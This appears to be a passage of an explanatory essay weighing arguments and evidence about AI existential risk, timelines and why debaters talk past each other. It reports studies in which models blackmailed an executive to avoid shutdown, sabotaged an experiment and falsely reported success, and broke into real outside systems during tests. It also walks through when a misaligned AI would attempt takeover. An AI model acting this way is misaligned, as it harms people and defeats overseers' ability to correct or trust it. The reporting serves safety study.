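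All of these values are well below 1, but they hold only if the pace has settled. If much of the speed-up came from researchers adopting new tools, it is partly a one-time gain and f is lower. If AI can do a larger share of the research with each new model, f is rising, and a measurement from October 2026 can't show where it will stop.

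## Does showing that an AI catastrophe is possible show that it is likely?

The danger from AI depends on what it does with its abilities as well as on how fast it improves. Arguments about what it will do take the same three forms as arguments about timing. "A truly intelligent machine would have to be kind" and "nobody could ever control a superintelligence" are both impossibility claims. A laboratory test in which a language model blackmails an executive is an existence proof that models can do such things. "There is a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070" is a rate claim, where an existential catastrophe means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A possibility argument can't establish that probability, just as it can't establish when AI will reach a given level of ability.

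### Intelligence and kindness

*The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), gives the best-known reply to people who expect intelligence to bring kindness. Its orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence could therefore devote itself to counting the grains of sand on one island.

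Bostrom argues that a system could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to understand moral facts. This is his answer to an opponent who might say that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is morally right and then want to do it. His answer holds even if moral facts exist and everyone who fully understands them acts on them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could be an excellent planner. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis using agents that could exist, at least on paper. One is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, which works equally well whatever goal it is given.

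If even one highly intelligent agent without kind goals is possible, high intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness. But Bostrom's orthogonality thesis doesn't establish how likely such agents are. He explains in a footnote that it concerns what is logically possible, not how easy it would be to give a superintelligence a particular goal. A pack of cards can be in any of about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders, but new packs nearly always come in the same order because of how the factory makes them. Similarly, to estimate which goals AI systems will have, people need to know how developers make those systems.

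Bostrom thought a machine that cares only about the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. This seemed reasonable when people expected programmers to write goals by hand, but it fits language models badly. They learn a great deal about what people value from human writing, before anyone trains them to be helpful. But knowing what people value is different from caring about it, so this weakens Bostrom's guess without showing that the opposite is true.

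### Why different goals might lead to similar behaviour

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate aims would help with almost any final goal. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even an agent that wanted only 32 paperclips could use more resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32.

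He adds qualifications that people often leave out. Gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that can't do it easily or that faces equally powerful rivals. Intelligence has drawbacks too. A young sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a rock, then fixes itself there and digests part of its own brain.

An AI may also have a reason to seek power but not enough reason to try. Suppose an AI with unwelcome goals can get 60% of what it wants by cooperating with people. Trying to take control would get it everything if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, so the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 60%. With the same goals, it would cooperate if its chance were 5% and try to take control if its chance were 99%. Bostrom warns of such a sudden change in behaviour. On this reasoning, we should expect a weak AI to behave well whether or not its goals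 are safe, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of how a much stronger AI would behave.

The example assumes an AI that has a stable long-term goal and weighs its chances of achieving it. It is uncertain whether developers will build such systems, and other uncertain steps separate instrumental convergence from a catastrophe. Luuk lists six conditions for a fast catastrophe: (1) a superintelligent agent exists; (2) it either has or lacks the knowledge it needs; (3) if it lacks that knowledge, it acquires it quickly; (4) it quickly turns the knowledge into control over the world; (5) the combination makes it capable of catastrophe; and (6) it uses that capability. Bostrom's theses bear mainly on the sixth. Luuk gives no probabilities, and because the conditions describe only a fast catastrophe, multiplying estimates for them would leave out the risk of slower ones.

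### Can anyone prove that AI will never be safe?

Some people argue instead that safety is impossible. They often start from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It shows, roughly, that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program will behave in some particular way.

Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any program would ever launch a missile. We could take a program that has nothing to do with missiles and add an instruction to launch one when the program finishes. The checker's verdict on the new program would show whether the original ever stops. Determining whether a program stops is the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case, so the perfect checker can't exist. Similar reasoning applies to any other behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

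Rice's theorem allows a checker that sometimes answers "not sure". A checker that approves only programs with no connection to the missile controls will never approve a dangerous one, though it will reject many harmless ones. Engineers can also choose to write programs they can check. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that seL4, an operating system core with roughly 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. Language models are much harder to check, partly because nobody has written an exact specification of safe behaviour for them.

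The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his argument from an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. To guarantee safety forever, developers would have to write the most complex software in history without bugs and keep it that way for a century or more, while it modifies itself and hostile people interfere. Nobody has ever done that with complex software. Formal proofs can reduce the uncertainty but never remove it, and a program that rewrites itself can store parts of its code elsewhere, where no proof about the program would cover them.

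Yampolskiy has a good case that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. His comparison of permanent safety to perpetual motion goes too far, because the laws of thermodynamics rule out perpetual motion and no known law rules out a very safe AI. AI could even stay safe permanently with some risk every year, if the risk fell fast enough. If the risk of losing control stayed at 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century would be 37%, and failure would be certain in the long run. But if the risk started at 1% and halved every year, the chance of never losing control would be 98%. Yampolskiy would need to show that people can't keep lowering the risk fast enough, which depends on how quickly safety research advances compared with AI.

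In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) tries to show mathematically that machine learning can't produce AI that is both safe and highly capable. He starts from what he calls the enumeration paradox. Developers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for good behaviour, but teaching those rules fully would require examples of every case, which requires the list. He then gives five results: safe systems make up a vanishingly small share of all possible systems; checking safety is computationally hard; examples of rare disasters are too scarce to learn from; safety rules contain too much information for a network to store; and training for capability tends to work against safety.

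The paradox would apply equally to recognising cats. Nobody can list the rules for what a cat looks like or collect a picture of every cat, yet networks recognise new cats because they generalise from examples. The networks also make mistakes, so the paradox may be a fair argument against perfect safety, which Yao's conclusion mentions. The first of the five results is less worrying than it sounds, because useful things are often rare among all the possibilities. Whole numbers, for example, are easy to find even though they make up a vanishingly small share of all numbers.

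The result about checking is the most relevant one, but like the Ingenia Theorem, it only proves worst-case hardness. Yao counts a system as safe only if somebody proves that it won't cause a catastrophe on any possible input. He says his results also hold when some error is allowed, but one of his definitions, "ε-robust safety", still allows no exceptions, because it requires every input and every slight variation on it to avoid catastrophe. Particular cases can also be manageable, as with the travelling salesman problem. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking a common kind of neural network is NP-hard, and in the same paper they checked several safety properties of networks that help drones avoid collisions. Each of those networks had only 300 artificial neurons, though, so their success is weak evidence about whether a modern language model can be checked.

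Yao ends with a choice between limiting capability, finding new approaches to safety, and accepting some risk that verification can't rule out. Engineers have always accepted some risk of this kind.

### Aircraft, software and the last mistake

A system can be adequately safe without a general guarantee of safety. Nobody has proved that an airliner is safe in every possible situation, and Rice's theorem applies to its software as it does to any other. Yet passengers reasonably fly, and in 2024 airlines had seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights, according to the International Air Transport Association. Engineers achieved that record with spare systems, inspections, testing and careful investigation of crashes.

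Testing can put an upper limit on a system's failure rate without a proof. If a system passes n independent tests that resemble real use, with no failures, then its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Three million clean tests would put the rate below about one in a million. This works for aircraft parts because they don't behave differently during tests. It is much less reliable for an AI that can recognise a test, or for one that will face situations after release that nobody could recreate in testing.

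Yampolskiy responds to comparisons like this by arguing that one failure could be final. After two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up in the air in 1954, investigators traced the problem to metal fatigue, and designers learned from it. If the first serious loss of control over AI killed everyone, no one would be left to investigate it. Koçak and colleagues find that this is one of his main disagreements with LeCun, who expects AI to develop gradually and people to build countermeasures as problems appear.

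This reply is a strong reason to demand a much lower failure rate than airlines achieve, but it doesn't show that people can't achieve one. Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), separates two easily confused claims: that people have to succeed the first time an AI is capable of taking over, and that they can't learn anything useful from failures before then. The first could be true even if the second is false, since weaker systems may fail in similar ways without killing anyone. But if strong systems fail only in ways that weak ones can't, years of experience with weak ones could make people wrongly confident. We can't determine which it will be from Rice's theorem or the safety record of aircraft.

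### Carlsmith's six steps

Joe Carlsmith used such considerations in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power against their designers' wishes. He multiplied conditional probabilities, as in the ten-step forecast of AGI. In the table, a misaligned system is one that pursues aims its designers didn't intend.

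| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans strategically and has powerful skills | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
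| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His original numbers were judgements, not measured frequencies. The orthogonality thesis is a reason to give the third step a probability above zero, and instrumental convergence is a reason to take the fourth seriously, but neither explains why the probabilities should be 40% and 65% instead of 4% and 95%.

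News about AI progress mainly affects the first two steps. If both became certain, the result would rise only from 5.1% to 9.9%. The middle three steps matter far more. If the first two are certain, setting each of the middle three to 20% gives a total of 0.8%, while setting each to 80% gives 49%. Two people could therefore agree about timelines and about what is possible and still differ by a factor of 64.

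Reviewers of Carlsmith's report disagreed even more. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the risk above three-quarters, while Thorstad put it well below one in a million. Soares objected to the report's multi-stage structure, much as Yudkowsky had objected to that structure in other estimates.

### Is disaster the default?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They don't say when someone will build one. On their view, Carlsmith's first two steps remain open, but the rest are close to certain. Using Carlsmith's probabilities for the first two steps, the risk by 2070 would be about 52%.

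Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument with how AIs are trained. Developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI's behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals directly, so it may end up with goals that only happened to go along with high scores. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected people's ancestors for having offspring. People ended up liking sweet food, and then invented sweeteners with no calories. On this argument, a superintelligence would similarly have preferences that nobody chose, and it could probably satisfy them better in some way that had no place for human beings. It would also be able to get its way, even if people couldn't predict how, just as someone playing chess against Stockfish can predict that it will win but not which moves it will make.

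The chess comparison supports the claim that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humans. It doesn't show that a conflict would happen, since Stockfish plays to win because its programmers built it to. To show that, the argument relies on the comparison with evolution, which is where critics have focused. Evolution had one crude signal and couldn't look ahead. Developers can choose what a model learns from, test it in thousands of situations, inspect its internals and retrain it if they don't like the result. Other critics, including the philosopher William MacAskill, reply that imperfect goals needn't lead to extinction. An AI that cares a little about people might leave them alone, and one that dislikes risk might prefer a deal to an attempted takeover.

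Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a deal appeals only to an AI that might lose. In the earlier example, an AI with a 99% chance of success had no reason to accept 60%. This answer is weaker if the AI cares even slightly about people, because their survival is then part of what it wants. The book makes a good case that today's training gives developers imprecise control over what a system ends up wanting. It offers much less evidence that nearly every imprecise result would be lethal, and there is no superintelligence to test the claim on.

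### Blackmail in the laboratory

Testing existing models can at least show whether harmful behaviour ever appears without anyone asking for it. In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of 16 models from several companies. In the best-known scenario, a model managed email for a fictional company and could send messages without approval. It learned from the emails that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut it down that afternoon. In most versions, Anthropic had also given it a goal that conflicted with the company's new plans.

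Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme scenario, some models left the executive to die by cancelling an emergency alert. Anthropic called that setup "extremely contrived".

The study showed that safety training had not made such behaviour impossible in these models. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical before they went ahead, so simple confusion doesn't explain every case. But the 96% rate comes from a situation that researchers built to leave the model few other ways to protect its goal. When they removed both the conflict of goals and the threat of replacement, the models almost never blackmailed anyone.

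The rate in ordinary use is roughly

P(blackmail) = P(such a situation) × P(blackmail, if in such a situation).

The study measured only how often models blackmailed in its own version of the situation. Nobody knows how often real tasks resemble that situation. If one in ten million did, a model that blackmailed 96% of the time in such tasks would do so about once in 10.4 million tasks overall. That is rare, but it would still mean 96 cases in a billion tasks.

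Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. In one variation, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real. The model resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that the scenario was a test. This counts against the idea that it blackmailed only because it thought it was being tested, though what a model writes doesn't always reflect why it acts as it does.

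In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for newer failures and openly described their method. They invented scenarios, ran them, read the transcripts and adjusted the details to bring out interesting behaviour. In one scenario, a model worked on an experiment it had already objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a file so that the experiment would run without doing anything, reported that the run had succeeded, and admitted the change only when asked directly.

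Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and ten other models never did in a combined 200 runs, though most of them sometimes interfered openly. Lynch and colleagues warn against using these rates to rank models, because they developed the scenario partly on Gemini and another version might have led a different model to interfere secretly. The samples are also small, so a model that never interfered secretly in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to 16% in the same scenario. Gemini wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, but it hid its interference about as often in the other eight.

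Developers can train such behaviour away, at least on the tests they know about. heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in Anthropic's evaluation. According to Anthropic, training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas was enough to bring the rate to zero, although the test involved using tools rather than giving advice. This favours the critics of Yudkowsky and Soares, because the training generalised as the developers intended. The results are less encouraging for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios more like the test. Its rate on the test was close to zero, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than later models.

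### Incidents outside the laboratory

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that the public versions have.

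Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models broke into outsiders' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

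Nine in 43 is 21%, while four in 481 million is less than one in 100 million. Neither figure is the rate in ordinary use, because the first comes from hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, and most of the 481 million transcripts came from work in which the model had no opportunity to reach an outside system. These incidents are stronger evidence than the blackmail study in one respect, because nobody designed them to produce a failure. They show that models can do real harm when people misjudge what a test allows, but they do not show that a model has the goal of taking over.

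### METR's review of the current risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the overall risk from the company's models and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. It argues, among other things, that the models probably lack strong abilities to act in secret, that hidden and severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from most other misalignment. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the previous report rated the risk "very low".

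Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't check much of the evidence behind it.

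METR had reached similar conclusions before. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also relied on the models' limited capabilities. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) relied partly on the weeks Claude Opus 4.6 had already been in use without a major incident. Both are sensible reasons to think that a particular model is safe enough, but not that a much more capable one would be. An AI that can't yet succeed at a takeover would cause few incidents whatever its goals were. The limitations Anthropic lists in the August report include the possibility that dangerous abilities and tendencies will change suddenly as models grow.

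## Why do the two sides keep answering claims the other did not make?

People often confuse claims about whether superintelligence is possible with claims about when or how it will arrive. They hear "not soon" as "never", or "current methods will fail" as "all methods will fail". Some cite the human brain in reply to someone who says that superintelligence is unlikely this decade, though the brain's existence is only evidence that it is possible. Others answer the claim that superintelligence is possible by listing things language models can't do, though such a list covers only current systems. Some people also change what AGI means partway through, and both sides tend to assume that the other has to prove its case.

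### "Never", "not soon" and "not this way"

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport objected that Yudkowsky warns about what a superintelligent machine would do without explaining how anyone would build it. Newport compared this to a lecture on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus, and wrote that he would start worrying about fences once someone convinced him that cloning was close. His objection was about how far off superintelligence is, but one reader thought the underlying disagreement was that Newport didn't believe AI could ever truly be intelligent.

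Another reader, a safety researcher who also doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence, asked Newport which of three things he meant. To the claim that superintelligence is impossible, the researcher replied that brains run on algorithms, and that chips could run those algorithms faster and at larger scale. If Newport was sure it was more than 20 years away, the researcher thought that was overconfident, because several new approaches to AI could appear in that time. And if he thought it might or might not come within 20 years, the researcher said it was worth discussing now, since people plan that far ahead for retirement and infrastructure. The researcher used the argument about brains only against the claim of impossibility, which is the only one of the three it answers.

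Newport's later writing still invites the confusion. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) wrote that nobody knows whether superintelligent machines are possible, that if they are, people are many key innovations away from building them, and that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. The first statement is about what is possible in principle, the second is about how far away superintelligence is, and the third is about one method of building it. The title's phrase "fairy tale" suggests that superintelligence will never exist, which Newport doesn't claim in any of the three statements.

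Newport may have misunderstood Yudkowsky too. When the journalist Ezra Klein asked Yudkowsky in an interview about critics who think progress is stalling, Yudkowsky mentioned "Johnny-come-lately kids". Newport took this to mean that newcomers had no right to take part. According to the safety researcher, Yudkowsky meant people who know only language models and conclude that if these can't become superintelligent, nothing can.

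A similar confusion seems to lie behind a forum question titled *Why are we worried about ASI if current techniques will not lead to intelligence explosion?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) Someone who replied saw two possible meanings. The questioner might have wrongly believed that the post under discussion ruled out an intelligence explosion, or might have thought an explosion improbable or impossible and wanted an argument for danger that didn't depend on one. Unlike most people in these debates, the person replying asked which was meant before answering.

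### An argument about AGI by 2032

In October 2025 a sceptic posted a long argument on a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. The sceptic put the chance of AGI by 2032 at well under 0.1%, less than the chance of the Green Party's Jill Stein winning the 2028 presidential election. The table lists the main claims, including one by a safety researcher who became the sceptic's chief opponent.

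| Claim | Kind of claim | Reply | Did the reply address it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic: AGI by 2032 has a chance well under 0.1% | Rate | AI is so fast and cheap that it could automate work while lacking some human abilities | No. It describes a route but gives no date |
| Sceptic: only AI that learns from as little data as people do could automate all labour | Impossibility, for one type of AI | Self-driving cars already do useful work without learning that way | Partly. It covers one job, not all labour |
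| Sceptic: language models won't scale up to AGI | Impossibility, for one method | The safety researcher agreed | There was nothing to dispute |
| Sceptic: a new approach is extremely unlikely to go from first idea to AGI in seven years | Rate | Language models went from obscurity to passing very hard exams in seven years | Yes, though it is only one case |
| Researcher: people should prepare for AGI even if it is unlikely | Advice | The post took no position on preparing | Yes. The advice doesn't contradict the forecast |

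The reply in the first row most clearly answers "unlikely" with "possible". The commenter compared AI to a plane that doesn't need to flap its wings, and admitted to showing only ways such a system could replace people. But the commenter also made a claim about the rate of progress, offering to bet a lot of money that within two years AI would produce new mathematics by combining existing results. The sceptic replied that mathematicians were using language models only as search tools, but agreed that if a model could read the literature and come up with new proofs, that would count as a novel idea. AI met that standard in 2026, well within the two years, so the commenter was clearly right about mathematics, though the forecast for AGI remains open.

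The meaning of AGI also changed during the exchange. The sceptic had defined it as a system that thinks, plans and learns as people do, and needs no more data than they do, but the replies were soon about automating "most/all/some" work, which is a much easier standard to meet. When a commenter cited evidence that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, the sceptic replied that a parked car is perfectly safe, and that a machine that could drive, load dishwashers and work on an assembly line still wouldn't be AGI. Another commenter joked that AI would hunt down the last human being, who would die saying "you don't really count as AGI". A system could indeed fail the sceptic's definition and still be dangerous.

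The safety researcher skipped most of the post because it was about language models, on which the two agreed. The researcher objected to the fourth claim and suggested a starting estimate near 50%, because some developments in AI take less than seven years and others take more. The sceptic answered that language models still weren't AGI after seven years. The researcher pointed out that this showed only that a new approach could take longer, not that seven years was extremely unlikely to be enough. The sceptic then conceded that the claim rested on intuition, and offered slower precedents, such as the 41 years between the invention of a standard training method for neural networks and its breakthrough in image recognition.

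Only near the end did they discover that they had been arguing about a number nobody had stated. The researcher had attacked "extremely unlikely" as if it meant below 10%, and later below 0.1%. The sceptic had given the 0.1% for AGI by 2032 overall, but had never put a number on how fast a new approach could develop. If language models can't get there, the two are related by

P(AGI by 2032) = P(someone finds the right approach in time) × P(it reaches AGI by 2032, if so).

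The sceptic called the first factor basically unknowable. But if it could be anything up to 1, one can be confident that the product is below 0.1% only if one is confident that the second factor is too. The sceptic declined to estimate the second factor, so the researcher's complaint about overconfidence was justified. The researcher would not have objected to a claim of "below 20%".

They also argued about planning. The researcher wrote that nobody leaves a space heater next to the curtains just because a fire isn't guaranteed, and that a 10% or even a 1% chance of disaster can be reason enough to act. The sceptic replied, correctly, that whether to prepare is a separate question from whether AGI is likely by 2032, though it was the sceptic who had raised the subject by calling it unwise to plan one's whole life around such scenarios. People can plan for something without believing it is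 probable, but how much they should spend on it depends on the probability, so the forecast matters even to someone who accepts the researcher's argument. A precaution that would certainly prevent a loss is worth up to 20% of that loss if the chance of it is 20%, but only up to 0.1% if the chance is 0.1%.

### Who has to prove what?

Newport expected people who worry about superintelligence to show that it is close. A reader of his essay agreed, saying there is no proof it will ever happen. A safety researcher replied that there is also no proof China will invade Taiwan within 20 years, but people should still plan for it.

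*Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written dialogue between two researchers, Abram and Tsvi, is also mainly about the burden of proof. Tsvi wanted to argue that AGI isn't extremely likely within ten years. Tsvi says Abram put the probability of rapidly self-improving general AI by 2029 at around 50%. Those positions don't strictly conflict, because someone could give 50% for 2029 and 70% for 2035 without calling either extremely likely.

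Tsvi complained that people who expect AGI soon leave out a premise. They observe that AI keeps succeeding at new tasks and conclude that it will soon succeed at truly creative ones, without saying what justifies the step. Abram addressed this complaint directly by trying to justify the step. Abram argued that training on human writing limits a model to roughly what people can write, but that companies had already changed their methods twice, adding human ratings of answers in 2022 and practice on problems with checkable answers in 2024. Each change raised the limit, and Abram expected more.

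Pessimists about AI safety often say that fixing one problem at a time isn't enough, because the first problem that people miss could be fatal. A listener named Mateusz suggested that, by the same reasoning, anyone who expects superintelligence soon needs a general theory of intelligence, and can't just propose a fix for each weakness that sceptics name. Abram answered that the cases differ because researchers who fail to make AI more capable can try again. That is right, but every retry takes time, so being able to retry is a better reason to expect success eventually than to expect it by 2029.

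Neither side can treat its view as the default. A forecast of 0.1% needs as much support as one of 50%, and the claim that nobody can know doesn't support either forecast.

### Sorting the premises

Comment threads show that these mismatches happen but not how often. Koçak and colleagues studied disagreement on a larger scale by using language models to analyse 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast released between 2018 and March 2026. Two models separately extracted each guest's conclusions about AI's risks and the premises behind them, then a third compared the results and made the final decision. The models sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, causes, values and definitions.

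For existential risk, the researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified 82% of these pairs as inconsistent. The researchers then looked for root disagreements, meaning those that wouldn't disappear if the speakers settled some other disagreement first.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
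|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions (the remainder) | 5.5% | 4.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements are about causes and forecasts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and disagree mainly about how gradually AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

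Definitions come last, but this is weak evidence that confusion over words is a minor problem, because the method is designed to find incompatible claims about the same proposition, not cases where two people use one word for different things. The method also assumes that speakers are coherent. About three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise, which the models filled in to complete the argument. This could hide the slips that cause people to talk past each other.

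The comparison of LeCun and Yampolskiy may contain such a slip. LeCun's conclusion that the risks are manageable conflicts with Yampolskiy's claim that control is effectively unsolvable in the long run, but not with Yampolskiy's claim that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, since a risk can be manageable without a guarantee.

The evidence is also limited because the speakers are all guests on one podcast, many never debated each other, and the reasons they gave may not be why they hold their views. Two reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, found nothing invented and had no reservations about 196 of them. This suggests the extraction was reliable, but it doesn't test the later step, in which models decided where two arguments conflict.

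### Is there a middle ground?

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but reject the picture of it as a potentially superintelligent species. Many readers have looked for a position between theirs and that of *AI 2027*. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain why they think this is hard. Each view is a package of assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence that support one another, so someone who combines parts of both may contradict themselves. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about the whole package.

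Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim in "AI as Normal Technology" is that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that deployment is slow even when capabilities improve quickly. Readers often take this to mean that capabilities will stall. Interest in the essay rose after GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, because how well a single model performs is not evidence for or against their view.

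The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, published a long response to Narayanan and Kapoor that they felt mostly talked past them. He regards self-improving AI as a main crux, a question whose answer would change his mind about the larger dispute. They don't, because they think the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie largely outside the AI, where a better design can't remove them. They had also predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander answered that evolution had no reason to make humans the best possible forecasters. But their prediction was about trained teams with good tools, so an answer about unaided brains doesn't address it. Their prediction also gets harder to refute the more tools the people may use.

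Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the difficulty of holding a middle position. They themselves write that their arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, so a person can accept one set and doubt the other. Someone could believe that AI will change most jobs slowly and also that a company could lose control of a powerful model before most jobs have changed. Narayanan and Kapoor have also worked with the *AI 2027* team on a joint statement of what both sides agree on.

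The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) takes another middle position in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He divides the case for imminent superintelligence into three claims: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce systems far better than people at nearly everything, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each claim combines a direction of change with a speed and a scale. Williams leans towards what he calls responsible scepticism, which accepts that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle do whatever people do. He thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that the changes will be slower and smaller than enthusiasts expect, and he knows of no conclusive argument even for that.

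This lets both sides say exactly how much they are conceding. A sceptic can agree that AI will increasingly do AI research and still reject 2027 as the date. But agreement on direction is less useful than it may seem, since Good was arguably right about the direction in 1965 and nobody could tell from that when to prepare. What governments should do by 2028 depends largely on the speed, which remains in dispute.

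Almost every discussion of AI safety that Noah Smith comes across in San Francisco or on technology blogs is about whether self-improving AI is near and whether to slow down to prevent it. He increasingly doubts that safety debates should revolve around such an intelligence explosion. His doubt is reasonable whatever one thinks of the explosion, because someone who refutes it may wrongly believe they have refuted the danger. The Claude models that broke into outsiders' systems during tests did so without an intelligence explosion. The speed of progress still matters for safety, because it affects how long people have to find and fix such failures.

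### Perhaps they understand each other perfectly well

A critic could object that the two sides understand each other and disagree because they weigh the evidence differently. The 82% figure supports this objection, as does a study in which forecasters on opposite sides could summarise each other's arguments. Some of the hostility also has causes other than confusion. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) told Pinker, a psychologist, that he had proposed a public debate because he thought Pinker's writing on AI was dishonourable, not because he expected a debate to find the truth.

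The critic seems largely right about people who keep talking, judging by these exchanges. If misunderstanding were the main cause of disagreement, clearing it up should bring the forecasts together. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the sceptic and the researcher eventually worked out what each had meant, but neither gave up their view. Abram agreed with many of Tsvi's criticisms of language models and admitted that Tsvi had refuted one early argument as written, but still thought continued progress was probable.

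Abram also reported that his forecast depended heavily on whom he had talked to most recently. His median for superintelligence was decades away after conversations with Tsvi and less than ten years away after conversations with Kokotajlo. He evidently understood both of them but lacked evidence strong enough to keep his estimate stable.

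## What happened when forecasters who disagreed about AI risk worked together?

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict events, has twice tested whether long, careful discussion brings forecasts of AI risk closer together. In 2022 it ran a large tournament, and in 2023 it paid 22 people with opposing views to spend eight weeks working out why they disagreed. The two sides ended both projects almost as far apart as they began.

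### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. The other 89 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Both groups made forecasts, explained their reasons in writing and tried to persuade one another. The Institute paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning.

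According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups differed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

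Critics blamed the format. About half the experts dropped out, and participants complained of slow comment threads and too many questions. Alexander doubted that anyone could absorb the arguments about AI in a couple of months of discussion that also covered many other topics.

The Institute also asked members of the public about extinction, and found that asking for odds instead of percentages lowered their estimates about a millionfold. One of its employees thought the tournament's participants were less prone to this, which is plausible because they were used to probabilities. But nobody had tested this, so the very small numbers in these studies may depend partly on how the researchers asked for estimates.

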